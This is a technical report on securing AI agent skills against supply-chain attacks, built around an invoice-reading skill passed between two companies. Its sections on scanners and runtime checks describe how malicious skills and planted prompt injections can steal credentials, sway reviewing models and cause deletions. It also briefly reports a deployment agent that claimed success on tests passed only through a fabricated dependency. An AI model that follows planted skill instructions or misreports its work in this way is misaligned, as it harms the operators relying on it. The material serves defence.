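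Related mistakes affect repositories and private packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models asked to fetch recently popular GitHub projects by name invented the owner for 92% of the projects, and that some of the resulting addresses were free for anyone to register. An attacker can also cause the error on purpose, since *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) reports that a malicious skill can influence which packages an agent chooses. When an agent can't obtain a package, it may write a replacement. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an automated setup system that reported success after tests had passed only because of such a replacement. Beta's runtime should therefore install from the lockfile and never from a name that its agent remembers or guesses.

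### A bill of materials for invoice-reader

A lockfile tells an installer what to fetch. A bill of materials is for everyone else who needs to know what is inside, such as Beta's security team. One for invoice-reader could look like this (the values are invented):

```
identity
  name and version:  invoice-reader 1.0.0
  publisher:         Company Alpha, account 48213
  list written by:   Alpha's release service, 1 December 2026
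hash
  archive:           5be2...90d4
dependencies
  package:           example-pdf 4.2.1, hash 71fc...0a3e
  package:           example-dates 2.0.3, hash c9d0...b812
  indirect package:  example-fonts 1.8.0, hash 3e67...f4d5
  interpreter:       Python, exact version
  other skills:      none
  services:          none
  web addresses:     none
  tested with:       model name, exact version
permissions
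  files:             read the chosen PDF
  commands:          run read_invoice.py
  network:           none
  credentials:       none
provenance
  record:            hash of the signed provenance statement
known flaws
  example-fonts 1.8.0: crashes on a damaged font, fixed in 1.8.1
  last checked:      1 December 2026
```

Alpha can't put the list inside the archive because the list contains the archive's hash, and adding the list would change that hash. Alpha can publish the list next to the archive and sign it separately, or include it in the folder with hashes of only the other files.

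Writing "none" is useful because, if the services line were missing, Beta couldn't tell whether invoice-reader uses no services or nobody had checked. The permissions are only Alpha's claims, so Beta has to enforce or test them.

A record of known flaws needs a date because people can find new flaws while the skill stays the same. If Alpha put known flaws in the signed list, it would have to sign a new list each time somebody found one. It would be easier for Alpha to keep them in a separate file and update that. Beta can also check the signed list against a vulnerability database itself, which is better than trusting Alpha to report new flaws promptly.

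### What the newer formats add to an SBOM

The two main SBOM formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can now list AI models and datasets as well as packages, and CycloneDX can also describe network services, so it could hold the address of an MCP server. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue that neither format links a model's weights to the data and code that produced them, and propose signed records that do. According to Jia and colleagues, the existing formats also have no component type for a skill. Alpha could list invoice-reader as an ordinary component and put its permissions in custom fields, but other companies' tools would probably ignore those fields.

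Several researchers have proposed formats to fill these gaps. They describe different things, so Beta might need more than one.

| Format | What it describes | What it adds to an ordinary SBOM | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skill Bill of Materials | Installed skills | Skills as components, in CycloneDX form | Working command in SkillFortify |
| SkillBOM | One skill and everything it leads to | Links from skills to other skills and to services | Working tool, run on 1.43 million skills |
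| Agent Bill of Materials | An agent program | Models, prompts, tools, memory and the links between them | One specification with a validator, and one working generator |
| Per-run Skill-BOM | One run of an agent | Which skills took part | Design pattern only |
| AgentRiskBOM | A deployed agent | What the agent may do, and when it must ask | Prototype command-line tool |
| Semantic MCP-BOM | An MCP server | Tool descriptions, risky inputs and trust boundaries | Research code |

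The first two suit invoice-reader best. Companies can load the Agent Skill Bill of Materials into the CycloneDX tools they already own. SkillBOM can also convert to and from the standard formats, and Jia and colleagues have tested how accurately their program fills it in.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) supplies a specification and a validator for the Agent Bill of Materials. The validator checks whether a document has the right fields, but not whether its contents are true. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that works out the contents from an agent's source code. Wang, Hou and colleagues ran it on 5,399 programs. It covers agents that developers build with frameworks such as LangGraph, but not finished products such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes, which are the most likely to install a public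 skill.

Beta can't tell from a list of installed skills which of them was active when something went wrong. A per-run Skill-BOM would show this, but *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a pattern for designers to follow. In the paper's comparison of eight existing systems with its recommended design, nearly all the gaps were in recording what happened during a run and learning from it. Even a complete record would show only that invoice-reader took part in a run, and Beta would still have to work out whether it caused the problem.

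AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) would describe Beta's agent rather than Alpha's skill. The record would list the agent's credentials, its memory, the tools it can use and the actions that need a person's approval. These details matter because the same invoice reader is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a payment system than on an empty test machine. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, such as removing an approval step, and their tool identified all of them. The tool can detect a change to an agent only if somebody updates the agent's record. They also report that their format reveals 100% of their risk categories, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM. This is weak evidence that their format is better, because they designed the categories and the fields together.

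If Alpha offered its reader as an MCP tool, the Semantic MCP-BOM would be more useful. It would record the tool's description and show whether an input, such as an email recipient, accepts any value. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) used it to look for four common design mistakes and got an F1 score of 0.727, where 1 would mean no missed problems or false alarms. Two other mistakes, such as passing text from a private email into an outgoing message, didn't show up in the inventory, and finding them required a log of the tools in use.

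### What the law asks for

The main US reference for software bills of materials (SBOMs) is a list of minimum elements that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2021. An SBOM should give each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and relationship to other components, along with the SBOM's author and when it was created. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed adding hashes, licences, the name of the tool that made the list and the stage at which it ran. Both documents are guidance, and they matter most to companies whose customers ask for an SBOM, as some federal agencies do. Neither includes a skill's permissions or the model it was tested on.

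The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of hardware and software products to draw up a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. The SBOM requirement takes effect on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They don't have to publish their SBOMs, so the Act wouldn't entitle Beta to see Alpha's.

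The Act doesn't mention skills, and whether it covers one probably depends on how the author supplies it. If Alpha sold invoice-reader in Europe, it would be hard to argue that the skill isn't software, because it includes a script. A skill made up only of written instructions is harder to classify. If Alpha's agent shared invoice-reader freely with no commercial purpose, the exemption for non-commercial open-source software would probably apply. A company that includes invoice-reader in a paid agent product would be responsible for it as a component of that product.

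Even with full compliance, Beta could miss the dependency it most needs to know about. A list of top-level dependencies would include example-pdf and example-dates but not example-fonts, the package with the known flaw.

### Whether anyone reads the list

A common complaint about SBOMs is that companies produce them to satisfy a customer and then nobody opens them. Dutta and Moharir summarise surveys that give this some support. Practitioners value the transparency but have trouble using the tools, trusting the contents and adopting SBOMs at all. The surveys don't establish how many SBOMs go unread, but they suggest that many companies get little out of them.

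Inaccurate lists make the problem worse. If an agent's dependency list has the gaps and unused entries that Vangala and Malik found, Beta gets no warning when somebody discovers a flaw in an omitted package, but does get warnings about code that never runs. People who get many such warnings learn to ignore them.

The best reply to the complaint is that an inventory can go unread until it is needed. Suppose Beta has 300 skills installed when a registry announces that example-fonts 1.8.0 contains malware. If Beta has kept an inventory for each skill, a program can search them all in seconds and list the skills to recall. Otherwise, somebody has to audit all 300 skills again, and some of their sources may have changed or disappeared.

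If a malicious version of a package appears, searching each skill's own files for the package's name can miss most of the skills that depend on it. In the collection that Jia and colleagues studied, 1,495 skills named the npm package rimraf directly and another 5,160 got it through other skills, so this search would find fewer than a quarter of the skills that depend on rimraf.

But a recall depends on complete inventories. The best of the ordinary tools in that study found 66% of packages. If Beta's inventories came from a generator with that rate and 30 of its skills used example-fonts, Beta would recall about 20 and leave about 10 running. Beta should therefore make its own inventory from the environment it actually installed and compare it with Alpha's. If a package appears in only one of the two, Beta needs to find out why before it runs the skill.

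## Checking what a skill does

Beta can confirm that invoice-reader is unaltered, find out who released it and list every package it needs, but these checks don't show what the skill will do with an invoice. Scanners, language models and trial runs all give useful evidence of what a skill does, but in a large registry most of the alarms from a typical scanner are false. Formal proofs can rule out some kinds of harm completely, but not the harm a model might do by following a skill's instructions.

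### Pattern scanners

A pattern scanner searches a skill's files for text and code that often appear in attacks, such as a command that sends passwords to a web address. The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, one of the scanners that ClawHub uses, lists 64 patterns in 16 categories. A newer NVIDIA guide, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, lists 68 in 17. SkillSpector can scan a folder, a ZIP file or a repository, and it does so without running the skill. It compares the text with its patterns, looks for dangerous function calls in the code, traces data from sources such as passwords to destinations such as the network, and looks up the skill's packages in a vulnerability database.

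The scanner then calculates a risk score. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and the total goes up by 30% if the skill includes scripts. SkillSpector recommends against installing anything that scores above 50. If invoice-reader had a single high-severity finding, it would score 25 × 1.3 = 32.5, which gets only a "caution". NVIDIA's guide is stricter with publishers, who should block a release over any high or critical finding until someone has fixed or formally accepted it.

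Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, tried both rules at Workloft, a small company. They ran SkillSpector without its optional language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 high or critical findings and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate. Three of these concerned agent settings that the company keeps broad on purpose, and four concerned two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, some from skills that quote a typical prompt injection to warn agents about it. The strict rule would have blocked 41 of the 107. When they planted ten malicious skills of their own, the strict rule blocked nine, while the score would have let four through. The test was small and used homemade skills, but Beta should still adopt the strict rule and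 have a person review whatever it blocks.

NVIDIA reports that SkillSpector's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, is about 87% with the language model turned on, but gives no test set or detection rate. Bhardwaj reports almost the same precision, 86.7%, for the scanner used in Liu and colleagues' December count, which NVIDIA cites as the research behind SkillSpector. NVIDIA may have reused that figure. If so, it describes a different program, which looked for vulnerabilities of every kind.

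### Review by a language model

A language model can use the surrounding text to distinguish a warning about prompt injection from an actual injection. The simplest way to check a skill with a model is to put the whole skill into a single request and ask for a verdict with reasons.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) tested this method with Claude Opus 4.6 on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. The model wrongly flagged only 3 of the 502 harmless skills. It caught 69% of the malicious ones, but only 14 of the 44 that came from real attacks. The researchers generated the other 360 themselves, using two published methods.

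They also ran the rule-based part of a Cisco scanner on the same skills. It caught 35% of the malicious skills and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. It caught 17 of the 44 real attacks, slightly more than the model did. So a model's approval is weaker evidence that a skill is safe than its low rate of false alarms might suggest. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may catch more.

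A hidden instruction in the skill could also sway the reviewing model, so NVIDIA adds protective wording to its prompt.

### Following data across files

Wang and colleagues built MalSkills to catch attacks that an author has spread over several files, like the fake troubleshooting aid whose instructions, settings and script all looked routine on their own. It works in three steps:

1. It lists the sensitive operations in the skill, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. A set of 2,665 rules finds them in code, and a language model looks for those that the prose only implies.
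2. It works out what each operation acts on and draws a graph of where the data goes. For the troubleshooting aid, the graph connects the cloud credentials to the diagnostic bundle and the bundle to the upload address.
3. It compares the graph with known patterns of attack, then has a language model judge the result in context.

The MalSkills team tested the tool on 100 malicious skills from known attacks on ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. It caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. Cisco's full scanner, which also uses a language model, caught 93 of the 97 malicious skills on which it gave a clear verdict, but flagged 22 of 94 harmless ones.

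Removing the model's final judgement raised false alarms from 5 to 49. Removing the rules that find operations in code cut detections from 92 to 27. Removing either of the other two parts, the model's search for operations or the list of attack patterns, changed almost nothing. Rules were good at finding what a skill can do, and the model was good at deciding whether it mattered. The choice of model also made a big difference, with detections ranging from 70 to 95 and false alarms from 5 to 24 across five models.

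All 100 malicious skills came from known attacks, so they are probably easier to catch than the average malicious skill. In a more informative second test, the team ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Reviewers read all 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those, 262 were on ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, all of which already claim to run security checks. About nine in ten of the 400 stole data.

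### Comparing the description with the behaviour

Wu, Li and Liu propose Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV), which instead checks whether a skill does only what its author has declared. All three work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose research arm, Unit 42, gives a shorter account of the method in *Trust No Skill*.

BIV uses a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data over the network. One part of the program reads the skill's header and description and lists the declared capabilities, D. Another reads the code and instructions and lists the actual ones, A. Wherever a language model contributes to a list, it has to quote the passage that supports its claim. The program then subtracts one list from the other:

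undeclared = A − D

unused = D − A

Suppose the description of invoice-reader lists reading a PDF and running a script, but the script also sends data over the network. Beta then knows to ask Alpha about this undeclared capability. A capability that is declared but not used is usually left over from a template.

BIV gives this evidence and the skill to a language model, which reaches a verdict. An ordinary program can overrule the model only by marking the skill as malicious, which it does whenever the evidence includes a high-risk combination, such as downloading a file and then running it.

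BIV caught 93% of the malicious skills in the 906-skill test and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. It caught 28 of the 44 real attacks, or 64%, twice as many as the same model found in a single reading. Since nearly nine in ten of the malicious skills in the test were synthetic, 64% is a better estimate of the detection rate Beta would get.

The team also ran BIV on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry. In 80% of them, it found at least one mismatch between declared and actual capabilities. An automated classifier attributed 81% of the mismatches to oversight and 19% to hostile intent, and rated 8.8% of all the skills malicious. That is about thirty times the share that ClawHub's own reviewer rated malicious in May, and most of the 8.8% are probably false alarms. The researchers checked samples of the capability lists by hand, but not the intent labels, and they describe the flagged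 skills as candidates for review.

Even a perfect comparison would only show whether a skill's declaration matches its behavior. A skill that declares that it uploads every invoice to its author would pass. BIV also records that a skill sends data but not where it sends it, so a call to the skill's own service looks the same as a call to a stranger's. A declaration is more useful to Beta if it names exact addresses and folders.

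### Trial runs

A trial run shows what a skill does, regardless of how its author wrote it. It also covers the packages the skill installs, which most scanners don't read.

Beta would need a disposable machine with a copy of its agent, a mailbox of invented messages, false payment credentials and a set of test invoices. The agent has to be part of the test because the instructions in SKILL.md have no effect until a model reads them. Monitoring software outside the agent's control would record every file the agent or the script opened, every program they started and every address they tried to contact. An invoice reader is expected to read the test invoices but has no reason to touch the credentials, so any attempt to use or send them would be close to conclusive evidence that the skill is malicious.

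Trial runs have done poorly in published tests, but the results reflect the one program tested more than the method. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the pipeline that Liu and colleagues used for their January count caught 9 of the 100 malicious skills and flagged 10 of the harmless ones. The pipeline runs a skill in a container only if the skill matches a suspicious pattern, and Liu and colleagues designed it to measure registries rather than to screen individual skills. When Wang and colleagues reran it on 57 skills from the January count that were still available, it detected only six.

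Several clean runs are better evidence than one, because a model may follow the same instructions differently each time. If a skill does something harmful at random in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after 100 clean runs, the skill could still do harm in up to about 3% of its runs. If Beta processes 1,000 invoices a month, that could affect 30 of them.

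The calculation also assumes that the test resembles Beta's real work. It doesn't cover harm that depends on a condition missing from the test, and the January count included many triggers that never fired. A trial run is therefore much better at confirming harm than at ruling it out.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, about the rate people have confirmed. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 144 true alarms (90% of 160) and 4,992 false ones (5% of 99,840), so fewer than 3% of its alarms are right.

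The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of skills that are malicious, c is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless skills that it flags. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published test results, again with 160 malicious skills in 100,000. The tests used different skills, so small differences between rows mean little.

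| Method | Source of the test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, without a language model | Alfred and Bob | 90% | 38% | 0.4% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | Wu, Li and Liu | 35% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Cisco's full scanner | Wang and colleagues | 96% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Single reading by a language model | Wu, Li and Liu | 69% | 0.6% | 16% |
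| MalSkills | Wang and colleagues | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| BIV | Wu, Li and Liu | 93% | 2.2% | 6% |
| Pipeline with a trial run | Wang and colleagues | 9% | 10% | 0.1% |

The single reading by a language model misses nearly a third of the malicious skills but still has the best result in the last column. Attacks are so rare here that the false alarm rate affects this result far more than the detection rate does.

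These estimates can also be too pessimistic. According to the table, only 3% of MalSkills' alarms should be right, yet reviewers confirmed 65% of its alarms in the seven registries. The 220 false alarms came to about 0.15% of the skills it scanned, compared with 5% in the smaller test. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the smaller test used only popular harmless skills, which may do more things that look risky, while many skills in a registry are short instructions with no scripts.

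The share of a scanner's alarms that are correct also depends on the share of skills that are malicious. During the campaign on ClawHub in early 2026, when about 12% of its skills were malicious, 71% of the alarms from the scanner in the first example would have been correct.

False alarms are a much bigger problem for a registry than for Beta. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the 5,136 alarms in the first example take 856 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. A company that installs 50 skills a year would get two or three false alarms from the same scanner, and one person could read the flagged skills properly in an afternoon.

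A registry could cut the work by acting only when two methods agree. If a language model with the rates in the table reread the 5,136 flagged skills, and its mistakes were independent of the scanner's, it would confirm 99 of the true alarms and 30 of the false ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms would be right, but the registry would miss 61 of the 160 malicious skills. In practice the two methods would share some mistakes, because unusual but harmless skills often trigger both.

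A clean scan would also lower the chance of an attack, from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 5,900 for a skill that Beta picked at random. But scanners tend to miss harm that depends on meaning, context or later changes. The same instruction can be sensible at one company and dangerous at another, and a scan covers only the files that existed when it ran. Beta should scan again whenever the folder's hash changes, and a skill that passes should still go through the next check.

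### What formal analysis proves

A scanner looks for signs of harm, while a formal analysis tries to prove that a certain kind of harm can't happen. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, the tool that also chooses versions of skills, does this for permissions. It divides what a skill can reach into eight resources, including files, the network and the command shell, and gives each an access level:

none < read < write < admin

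From the skill's code and text, the program infers the highest level the skill could need for each resource, and rounds up when it isn't sure. It then checks that

needed level ≤ declared level

for all eight. If invoice-reader declares no network access and its script contains a command that posts data to a web address, the program infers "write" for the network. "Write" is above "none", so the skill fails. If a skill passes, Bhardwaj's theorem guarantees that no run of it can exceed the declared levels. Computer scientists call such an analysis sound. It may reject a harmless skill, but it never misses an access of the kind it models. Engineers have used the same technique, abstract interpretation, to prove that flight software for the Airbus A380 is free of a certain class of errors.

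The guarantee covers only operations that SkillFortify recognises in the files. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it does not cover operations that a script constructs as it runs. He also distinguishes the theorem from the tool's performance as a malware detector. On 540 skills he generated for the test, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. Pattern matching alone caught all 250, and data-flow analysis added no detections.

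Bhardwaj built the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, which makes the lack of false alarms less impressive. Even at face value, zero false alarms in 270 harmless skills is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.4%. At that rate, only about one in ten alarms would be correct in the registry of 100,000 skills.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, covers the agent's tool calls as well as the skill's scripts. The aim is a property called capability containment, which means that every permission anyone uses or requests during a session is one that the skill declared. The proof has three parts:

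1. An analysis of the scripts shows that none of them can do anything outside the declared permissions.
2. The runtime sends every tool call through a single checkpoint, which rejects any call that needs an undeclared permission.
3. A search through possible sequences of calls, up to a fixed length, shows that none of them changes anything without leaving an entry in the audit log.

In Metere's worked example, a skill that summarises web pages declared that it would fetch pages and read saved copies. The first part of the proof showed that its script also wrote those copies. Writing them was harmless, but the operator had to declare the extra permission or change the script before the skill could pass.

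The published code is weaker than the theory. The first part assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, but the default version uses lists of text patterns, so it can miss anything the lists leave out. By default, the third part tries every sequence. With ten permissions and eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences (about 214 million), which a computer can check. But Metere suggests checking about 100 calls, and 11¹⁰⁰ sequences are far too many to try. A specialised solver can avoid trying them all, but an operator has to add one.

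In a companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), Metere gives each skill one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. A runtime can ask people for approval less often as the level rises. Until an operator has replaced the default analysers, it would be unwise to relax approvals for a skill just because it has reached the top level.

### What stays unproved

Neither proof covers how a skill's instructions affect the model. A program can work out everything a script might do because programming languages have exact rules. English doesn't, and a model may read the same sentence differently after an update or even on the next run. Bhardwaj leaves the model's behaviour out of his theorem for this reason. Metere assumes that the model may request anything and relies on the checkpoint to stop whatever the skill hasn't declared.

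The checkpoint can't stop a skill from doing harm with the permissions it declared. Invoice-reader, for example, has to return a bank account number. If its script returned the wrong number, Beta might pay a stranger, even though the skill had read one PDF, run one script and contacted nobody. The proof of containment would still be correct. A sentence in SKILL.md that led the agent to report a different number would have the same effect.

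Metere also claims too much about combinations of skills, saying that the method eliminates leaks between cooperating skills because one skill can't borrow another's permissions. But the agent can carry data from one skill to the next, as it did in Badhe and colleagues' test cases. To rule out such leaks, a proof would have to cover the flow of data through the whole workflow.

### Code that carries its own proof

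A proof of containment is most useful if Beta can check it without trusting Alpha. George Necula described how to do this in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). In his scheme, Beta publishes a safety policy, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area". Alpha writes the program, finds a proof that it obeys the policy, and ships the two together. Before running the program, Beta uses a small checker to confirm that the proof is valid and applies to exactly this code. This check is quick and mechanical, even when the proof took great effort to find.

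Metere applies the idea to skills. The skill's author supplies the results of all three parts alongside SKILL.md, with a signed statement that ties them to the folder. Beta's runtime reruns the analyses instead of accepting the results, and lowers the skill's level if any result differs.

This suits agent-written skills particularly well, because a valid proof holds even if a careless, deceived or misaligned agent wrote it. Beta has to trust only the checker, the policy and the rules describing how the programming language behaves. Beta must also choose the policy itself, because an agent that chose its own policy could prove something true but useless.

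Most everyday software is released without proofs of its behavior because they take so much work to produce. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. If agents write the proofs as well as the code, that work could shrink enough for proofs to become a routine part of releasing a tool.

Each proof would still cover only a narrow property. For example, it might show that a library can't crash with a memory error, but not that the library gives correct answers. If the agent had to fix a bug to complete the proof, the proof would cover only the repaired code and wouldn't protect anyone still running the old version.

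A check of invoice-reader would best start with its packages, because a PDF library often includes compiled code that handles files from strangers, and memory errors in that code can let an attacker take over the program. The script itself is in Python, which prevents most memory errors, so Alpha's agent would do better to prove other things about it. An agent could prove that a tool that unpacks archives, like the one in Shao and colleagues' experiments, never writes outside the chosen folder, whatever the archive contains. The proof would have to cover every library the tool calls, or state its assumptions about them.

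If Beta runs the script on a machine with no network connection, it doesn't need a proof that the script never contacts anyone. Proofs are more useful for properties that Beta can't enforce by restricting the script, such as the accuracy of the result. Alpha's agent could prove that any total the script reports equals the sum of the line items it has read. But it couldn't prove that the script read a blurred figure correctly, because there is no exact definition of a correct reading.

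Alpha can also reduce the part of the skill that nobody can prove by moving checks from SKILL.md into the script. For example, SKILL.md might include an instruction to compare the total with the line items, but that check depends on how the model interprets the instruction. If the script does the comparison instead, an agent can prove the check correct, and Beta's checker can confirm the proof.

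## What a consuming agent should require before it runs a skill

Beta may have a signature, a provenance record, a dependency list and a clean trial run for invoice-reader. It still has to decide which of these to require, in what order, and what to do if one is missing. These decisions depend mostly on what its agent can access while the skill is loaded.

### Checking before the model reads

The runtime should finish checking the skill before any of the skill's text reaches the model. If Beta's agent opens SKILL.md to judge whether the skill is safe, the instructions are already in the context of a model that can use Beta's credentials. Jiang and colleagues treat reading a skill's instructions as less risky than letting the skill act, but they warn that this holds only if the runtime blocks tool use while the model reads. Otherwise, a planted instruction can trigger a tool call.

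In some runtimes, checking a skill just before the model opens SKILL.md is too late, because skill descriptions enter the context at startup. The runtime has to check a skill before listing it. Claude Code can also run commands while it prepares a skill's text, and Xia and colleagues point out that these run before the model receives the text. The header of SKILL.md is written in a format called YAML, and some programs that read YAML will execute code hidden in the file, according to *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) by OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. Beta's runtime needs a YAML reader with code execution turned off.

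Metere's *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* has the strictest rule on timing. The runtime finishes its checks at startup, before it reads any outside input, and then locks the list of trusted signers and the set of loaded skills. A skill the agent finds mid-task has to wait for the next session. This would inconvenience Beta's agent, which found invoice-reader while working, but it prevents anyone from using an email or a web page to get a new skill loaded during a task.

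A language model can still help judge the prose, as long as it isn't the agent that will use the skill. Beta can use a separate model without tools, credentials or memory, and have the runtime accept only a verdict and supporting quotations from it. An instruction planted in the skill could still trick that model into approving the skill, but couldn't make it do anything else. Mend.io's *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* (2026) objects to scanners that are themselves skills for a similar reason, because they run with the agent's permissions, on the same kind of model, and share its blind spots.

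### The procedure

| Step | Evidence Beta should require | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The folder's hash matches the version under review, with no missing or extra files | Refuse to load it |
| 2. Signer | A valid, unrevoked signature from the identity that Beta has on record for Alpha | Refuse to load it |
| 3. Provenance | A signed record that names the expected repository, workflow and branch | Refuse if the record conflicts with expectations; reduce access if there is none |
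| 4. Dependencies | Exact versions and hashes for everything the skill needs, with no known serious flaw | Hold until someone replaces the part and reviews the result |
| 5. Behaviour | A scan, a review of the prose and a trial run | Hold for a person; refuse if the skill touched the false credentials |
| 6. Permissions | The skill needs nothing beyond what the task needs | Withhold the extra permissions; refuse if the skill can't work without them |
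| 7. Sandbox | Forbidden actions fail when Beta tries them from inside | Don't run it |
| 8. Approval | A person has seen the details of each irreversible action | Block the action |

The quick, exact checks come first. Comparing hashes takes milliseconds and runs none of the skill's code, while a trial run is slow and executes all of it. Beta can store the results of steps 2 to 5 with the hash and reuse them until the folder changes or somebody reports a problem.

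Conflicting evidence is more serious than missing evidence. If Alpha has never published provenance records, Beta can still run the invoice-reader skill with less access. But if Alpha's record lists a repository that Beta has never seen, a clean scan of the skill doesn't resolve that conflict.

For step 6, Beta needs a permission manifest. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a proposed standard, requires every manifest to include permissions, a risk tier and a hash of the contents. The manifest should also deny access to all network addresses except those explicitly allowed. The skill's author chooses the risk tier, so Beta should assign its own.

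Beta then compares the manifest with the trial run and the task. If invoice-reader declares that it reads files, Beta should grant it access only to the one PDF, not the whole disk. Permissions should also limit which operations a skill can perform. In an OWASP example, a skill is allowed to query a database, but a prompt injection causes it to delete records. The runtime allows the deletion because it checks only whether the skill may use the database tool. A read-only database login would block the deletion.

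A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. OWASP's *AST06 — Weak Isolation* recommends running skills in containers by default, with a separate process space for each skill, and running them directly on the host only if the operator explicitly chooses to. Separate process spaces keep two skills' scripts apart, but their instructions still end up in the same model's context. To separate the instructions too, Beta has to give each skill its own agent.

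A consuming agent should test its restrictions because blocking one tool may leave another way to do the same thing. Xia and colleagues set up LangChain's Deep Agents with a rule against changing a protected file. The rule stopped the file-editing tool, but a skill's helper script overwrote the file through the command shell. Requiring approval for each shell command prevented this.

### Invoice-reader with and without payment credentials

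Suppose Beta first runs invoice-reader in a container that holds an agent and one PDF but no credentials for mail or payments. The agent can connect to its model, but the script has no network access. The agent returns the four fields, and an ordinary program enters them in a spreadsheet.

A malicious skill could do little here, so Beta can relax several requirements. It could accept the skill from an unknown publisher after a clean scan, as long as it pins the hash and the versions of both packages. Nobody has to approve anything during the run.

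The skill can still return the wrong bank account, so the program that fills in the spreadsheet should compare each account with Beta's own supplier records and mark any difference.

In the second run, the agent that reads the invoice can also make payments.

| Requirement | No payment credentials | Payment credentials in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Optional, if Beta fixes the hash | Alpha and an independent reviewer |
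| Provenance | Optional | A full build record, plus a list from Alpha's runtime of what the author agent read |
| Dependencies | Exact versions and hashes | The same, with no unresolved flaw in the code that opens PDFs |
| Behaviour | A clean scan | A scan, a person's reading of every file, and repeated trial runs with a false payment system |
| Permissions | Read one PDF, run one script | The same, with no right to start a payment |
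| Sandbox | No network for the script | The same, with the credentials in a separate process |
| Approval | None during the run | Every payment to a new or changed account |

If Alpha can't say what its agent read while writing invoice-reader, the skill doesn't run in this setting, though it could still run in the first one.

The rule has to require approval for few enough payments that a person can check each one carefully. Suppose Beta pays 1,000 invoices a month, and 30 of them involve a new or changed account. At two minutes each, approving every payment would take about 33 hours, and the approver would soon stop looking closely. Approving only those 30 would take one hour. Payments to known accounts can go through without approval, up to a daily limit. Each approval request should show the old and new account numbers from Beta's records, because the skill could have influenced any explanation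 the agent writes.

Beta can avoid most of the stricter requirements by splitting the job. An agent in a container reads the invoice and passes on a supplier from a fixed list, an amount, a date and an account number. A separate program holds the payment credentials and rejects anything that doesn't fit those formats. Invoice-reader's prose never reaches the program that pays, so the first set of requirements is enough, except that Beta still needs the account comparison and the approval rule.

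### When a person has to approve

Metere, whose company makes software that applies his rules, argues that a signature alone is no reason to trust a skill. Without other evidence, a runtime needs a person's approval for every irreversible action. The four levels of his schema require fewer approvals as the evidence improves.

| Level | What the skill needs | Approval of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
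| Unverified | Nothing | For every action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it and attests that it stays within its declared permissions | Only for actions outside those permissions |
| Tested | It has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | The same, while the runtime keeps comparing its log with what actually changed |
| Formal | A program can check a proof that it stays within those permissions | The same as for tested skills |

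An action is irreversible if the runtime can't undo it alone, as with sending an email or a payment. A change to a local file is reversible if the runtime holds the change back until the runtime has confirmed it. If nobody answers a request in time, the runtime refuses the action.

When the runtime loads a skill, it checks that the signer has the authority to grant the claimed level. It also rejects any version older than one it has already seen. After that, the agent needs a person's approval to raise the skill's level or edit the skill during the session, and any approved edit produces a new skill that needs fresh verification.

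The test for the third level uses a correctness criterion:

D = S

D is the list of changes that happened to the files and systems under observation. S is the list of actions the runtime's log records as approved and completed. Each entry is an operation and its target, and repeated entries are counted separately. If the log shows one email to a supplier but the mail server also shows a second one to a stranger, the second email bypassed the approval step. If the log shows an email that the server never sent, the log is wrong.

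The criterion does not check the email's contents or payment amounts, so a payment of 9,000 to the right supplier passes even if the approver agreed to 900. It also does not detect a skill that reads data and leaks it through an unobserved channel. Metere acknowledges these limits and describes the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

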